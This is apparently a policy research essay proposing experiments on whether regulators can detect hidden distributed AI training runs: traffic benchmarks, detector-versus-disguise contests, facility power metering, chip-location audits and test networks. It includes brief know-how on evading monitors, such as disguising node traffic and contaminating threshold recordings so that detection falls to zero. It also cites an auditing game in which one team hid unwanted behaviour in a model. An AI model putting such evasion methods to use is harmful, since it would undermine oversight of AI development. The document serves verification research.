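A benchmark is a fixed set of cases on which anyone can test a detector. A traffic benchmark would need flow records from training nodes and from ordinary connections. The organisers of public runs, such as the one that produced Covenant-72B, could ask participants to record the traffic at their sites. Internet providers would supply the ordinary traffic, mainly from businesses, because a training node in a home already stands out by its traffic volume.

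Researchers could then add a node's traffic to the records of an innocent business. They should also run a few nodes in real offices, because traffic added to records afterward does not compete with the office's own traffic for bandwidth.

The main result would be the share of nodes a detector finds within a month at false-alarm rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. In the earlier example of 100 nodes among 10 million connections, about half the alarms would be real at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

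Testing for such a low rate takes many innocent connections. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarm on n independent connections is (1 − f)^n. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 100,000, the sample must be so large that a detector exactly at that rate would have only a 5% chance of raising none:

(1 − 1/100,000)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/100,000) ≈ 300,000

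As a rule of thumb, n is about 3/f. The number rises if the detector makes any mistakes.

| False alarms observed | Innocent connections needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

Many good detectors would fail a benchmark with only 300,000 connections. A detector that averages one false alarm per 200,000 connections, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm and failing. With 2 million connections and up to 12 false alarms allowed, it would have about an 80% chance of passing.

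The connections also have to be independent. An office that triggers an alarm on Monday will often do so again on Tuesday. If the correlation between days at the same office were 0.5, recording 1,000 offices for 300 days would produce 300,000 samples worth only about 2,000 independent ones. If there were no false alarms, researchers could conclude only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 670.

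Far fewer nodes would be enough. If a detector found all of 29 independent nodes, we could be 95% confident that its detection rate is above 90%. But 29 nodes running the same software amount to little more than one example, so the benchmark needs many different runs more than it needs many nodes.

Privacy is the main obstacle, because flow records show whom a customer contacts and when. Providers could remove the addresses, but then nobody could test whether a detector can link nodes to each other. It would be safer for providers to keep the records, run each detector themselves and release only the scores. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, describes a similar idea from the organisation OpenMined, in which auditors would test a company's model without receiving it and the company would not see the tests. Providers would also have to investigate each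 apparent false alarm, in case it came from a real node that nobody had declared.

A detector that found half the nodes at business premises, with a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, would contradict Rahman's "very low" rating for traffic monitoring, at least for evaders who use no disguise. If the best detectors from several teams missed most undisguised nodes even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, searching the public internet would look hopeless, since disguised nodes would be even harder to find.

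### Contests between detectors and disguises

A detector that works on the benchmark may fail when someone tries to evade it. The studies of chip measurements tested disguises, but the same researchers usually designed both the disguise and the detector. In a blind contest, separate teams would design them, and only an independent organiser would know which connections carry training.

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a precedent from AI auditing, a set of games in which one team hid unwanted behaviour in a model and another tried to find it. The games went through several rounds, and the researchers published the models and data. With language models, the auditors needed hints about what they were looking for. A traffic contest should therefore report separate results for detectors with and without hints about the disguise.

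Each round could work as follows:

1. The detector team submits a finished detector, which the organiser locks.
2. The disguise team trains a model to an agreed quality while trying to avoid detection. In some rounds it gets a copy of the detector.
3. The organiser mixes the traffic with innocent records and runs the detector.
4. Both teams see the result, and the detector team may improve its work before the next round.

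With 20 independent hidden runs per round, the organiser could tell a good detector from a mediocre one. A detector that finds 90% of runs would almost always find at least 15 of the 20, while one that finds 50% would do so only 2% of the time.

Training a large model 20 times in every round would be too expensive. The disguise team could train a small model but send as much data as training a large one would, so that the traffic is realistic. The organiser would have to repeat the most successful disguises on larger models, because a disguise may slow training by a different amount when the model is larger.

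The organiser should report how much extra computing each disguise needs to reach the same model quality, and how much quality the model loses if the computing is held fixed. If a disguise made detection no better than chance and needed less than 10% more computing, Rahman's premise that disguising traffic takes almost no extra computing would hold. If every disguise that hid most training runs needed at least twice the computing, evaders would need at least twice as much hardware or time, and either would expose them to other detection methods.

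Contests could also test detectors at known sites, where the disguise team should be allowed to tamper with the recordings a detector learns from. Kimpson found that when undeclared training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, detection of one type of hidden training fell from 100% to zero. The monitor still recognised ordinary training more than 99% of the time, so a routine check with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem.

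Successful disguises would help real evaders, so the organiser could publish detection rates and costs but share the methods only with people who build detectors.

### Power measurements at real facilities

The encouraging results for power meters come from single machines or from simulated data centres. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* studies the chips' own readings, also on a single chip. A useful experiment would put meters on individual racks and on the main supply of the same data centre, then compare their readings with the operator's log of what each chip was doing.

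This would test two assumptions in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues. They modelled the servers that answer users as a single group, but a real site may run many groups whose fluctuations in power partly cancel out. With 100 independent groups, the fluctuations would be a tenth as large relative to the total, which should make training easier to spot. They also generally assumed that the equipment between the chips and the meter doesn't alter changes in power. Batteries and power supplies might smooth out the rhythm used to detect training.

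The experiment should include a DiLoCo run, a run using Google's newer method, and small nodes of 8 or 16 chips in ordinary offices. Measuring power use at two or more nodes of the same run would show whether their power use rises and falls together. If it does, a monitor might be able to use that pattern to link them.

The number of sites matters more than the number of days, because a lift or cooling system whose power use resembles training will resemble it every day. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sites have such machinery, researchers would need to test about 300 sites that are not doing distributed training and find no persistent false alarms. Operators usually keep their power data secret, so getting access to enough sites may be harder than taking the measurements.

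Researchers should test the detectors on the new data without adjusting them first. If the detectors still recognised 90% of training windows with a 1% false-alarm rate, the simulated results would be much more credible. If the rhythm disappeared before it reached the main meter, monitors would need instruments on racks or chips, which would be more burdensome, but detection would still be worth pursuing.

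### Larger distributed runs

Rahman's claim that a developer could pass the legal thresholds with small nodes depends on training methods that nobody has tried at that scale. His model multiplies four efficiency factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The factors account for losses from long gaps between synchronisations, from compression, from averaging many copies, and from splitting one copy among several nodes. The first two losses are small in most of Rahman's runs. For example, a model of 250 billion parameters that synchronises every 50 steps loses about 9% from the gaps. The losses from averaging many copies and from splitting are larger and less certain. Rahman found that, with each copy split into eight parts, 2,000 nodes achieve 49% less quality-adjusted training under more pessimistic assumptions about splitting.

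Researchers can measure the loss from many copies in a single data centre, because the loss depends on how many copies there are and how often they synchronise, not on how far apart they are. They would train the same model on the same text with 1, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 copies and compare the results, then repeat the series with larger models.

A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 8,300 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, one run would cost about $21,000 and a series of 20 about $420,000, if running many copies of the model does not slow the chips much. These runs would be far below the European threshold.

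The 64-copy runs would be especially informative for that threshold. Rahman's cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP uses 34 copies, not far above the 20 that Covenant-72B combined in a round. His run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2,353 copies, each split between two nodes, so even testing 1,024 copies would still require some extrapolation.

A second series of experiments should test his estimates of model quality. They rely on a formula that other researchers fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and he says they could be too high or too low. Training a one-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens, roughly 50 times the usual amount, would show whether heavy overtraining is as wasteful as he assumes.

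If efficiency fell much faster than Rahman predicts, an evader would need many more chips and sites, and every method of finding them would work better. If it fell more slowly, the evader would need fewer. The tests would show how many sites a monitor has to find, but not whether it would find any particular one.

### Counting chips and finding a test network

MIRI expects that governments could locate the great majority of existing chips, and an audit could test this now. Manufacturers would give the auditors a random sample of serial numbers, and the auditors would try to trace each chip within, say, three months. A chip would count as located only if someone had read its serial number in person or the owner could prove it had been destroyed.

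By the 3/f rule, if auditors located every chip in a sample of about 430, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.7% of all chips were missing. In the earlier example of 10 million chips, the missing chips would then be too few for Rahman's run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 544 chips, so to rule it out with the same confidence, auditors would have to locate every chip in a sample of about 55,100. A small team could do the first audit if manufacturers cooperated, but the second would be a large international project.

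Finding nearly every chip in the smaller sample would make a registry much more credible for detecting the largest training runs. If several per cent were missing, a monitor could not rely on chip counts, especially if the missing chips had been sold in batches of hundreds. Manufacturers and their customers may object to sharing sales records, and an audit that left out China would provide little evidence about how well a global registry would work.

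To test whether inspectors can find nodes in practice, which the audit would not show, an independent organiser could set up a test network in ordinary commercial buildings and challenge a team of inspectors to find it. The network would need realistic traffic, power use, deliveries and staff, but not expensive chips. The building owners and any company whose records the inspectors used would have to agree.

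The organiser should run two versions:

- **Starting from nothing.** The inspectors get only the records and powers that a government would have. They must find the first node before a real run would have finished.
- **Starting from one node.** The inspectors are told where one node is and must find the others. This tests the claim by Rahman and MIRI that a single node can expose the whole operation.

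Some trials should have no network, to test whether the inspectors accuse an innocent company. The organiser would record how long each search took, how many innocent premises the inspectors visited, how many nodes they linked, and whether their evidence proved that the run as a whole exceeded the threshold.

If inspectors who started from one known node could regularly find most of the others, even a weak detector would be valuable, because it would need to find only one. If they usually found no others, they would need separate evidence for each node, and proving that a large run had taken place would take much longer.

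### What theory could add

A failed experiment shows only that certain detectors failed on certain data, not that detection is impossible. Someone may later invent a much better detector, as happened with the matching of Tor connections.

A mathematical proof could rule out every detector at once. Suppose researchers could show that, for any test a monitor might apply to one day of traffic, the chances of an alarm from a disguised node and from an innocent business differ by at most ε. After n independent days, a detector's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f would have to satisfy

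d − f ≤ nε

If ε were 1 in 10,000, no detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 could find more than about 3.7% of the nodes in a year.

Such a proof would hold only under its assumptions about what the monitor can see, how businesses behave, and how well the evader can copy them. Checking those assumptions would require the traffic benchmark. The proof would also cover only traffic, so a monitor could still find the node through its chips or staff.

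A proof that helped the monitor would establish a minimum trace that training must leave, such as the least data nodes must exchange to train a model of a given quality. Yossi Arjevani and Ohad Shamir proved in 2015 that some distributed learning methods need a minimum number of exchanges on convex problems, but their proof, like Stich's, does not automatically apply to neural networks. Any general result would also have to cover methods that train parts of a model almost independently, which could produce very little traffic. A minimum trace would help the monitor only if it were larger than the normal variation among innocent businesses.

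### Work under way by December 2026

Verification research grew quickly in 2026. In May, over 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop, which the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, several kinds of support were available around that time:

- The organisers offered quick research grants, with applications due by 8 June.
- Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field.
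- The Institute for Progress, a think tank, invited proposals on AI verification and evaluation. Winners would receive $10,000 and help in finding money and staff.
- RAND and the companies Amodo and Lucid Computing were hiring people to build prototypes.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues listed faster development of verification technology among seven priorities for the US government. At an earlier meeting initiated by the Future of Life Institute, about 40 people drew up plans for the field, as Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for MIRI, he describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres and asks outside experts to correct the draft.

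Most of this work concerns declared sites. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a given answer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The prototype needed about 72 times as much chip time as running the same model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

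*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) is more relevant to distributed training, and describes a device that would keep a verifiable record of all data passing through a declared cluster's cables. This should make it hard for the cluster to take part in a secret training run. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. But tools of this kind cannot detect training in a hidden data centre, as Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) notes of Lucid's and Amodo's methods.

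Even the tools for declared sites are unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, said in November that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. A week later, in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that they were not ready to use.

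Power measurement is the only one of the five experiments clearly in progress, and so far it has mostly been done on single chips. Companies that develop distributed training also produce some scaling results. No funder or research group appears to have announced a benchmark for training traffic, a random audit of chip locations, or a search for a test network.

### Which experiments should come first

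The order below reflects how much each result could change the answer, given the evidence so far.

1. **The chip audit and test network.** If governments can find nearly all chips, they can search thousands of sites instead of millions of connections, and the methods for known sites become useful against hidden runs. Nobody has measured whether they can.
2. **The traffic benchmark.** Success would overturn the most pessimistic part of Rahman's analysis. Failure would be less surprising, but it would tell governments to stop considering mass traffic monitoring. Providers could begin cheaply by counting how many businesses upload more than 4 terabytes a month.
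3. **The blind contests.** They would show whether a successful detector survives deliberate disguise. There is little point in holding one for traffic until a detector can find undisguised nodes.
4. **The scaling tests.** They could greatly change the expected cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, but probably not the conclusion that a run near the European threshold needs only a few dozen nodes.
5. **The power measurements.** Existing results already favour the monitor at known sites, and better ones would not help it find unknown sites.

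The work with the most visible support therefore comes last on this list, though it would move up if the chip audit succeeded.
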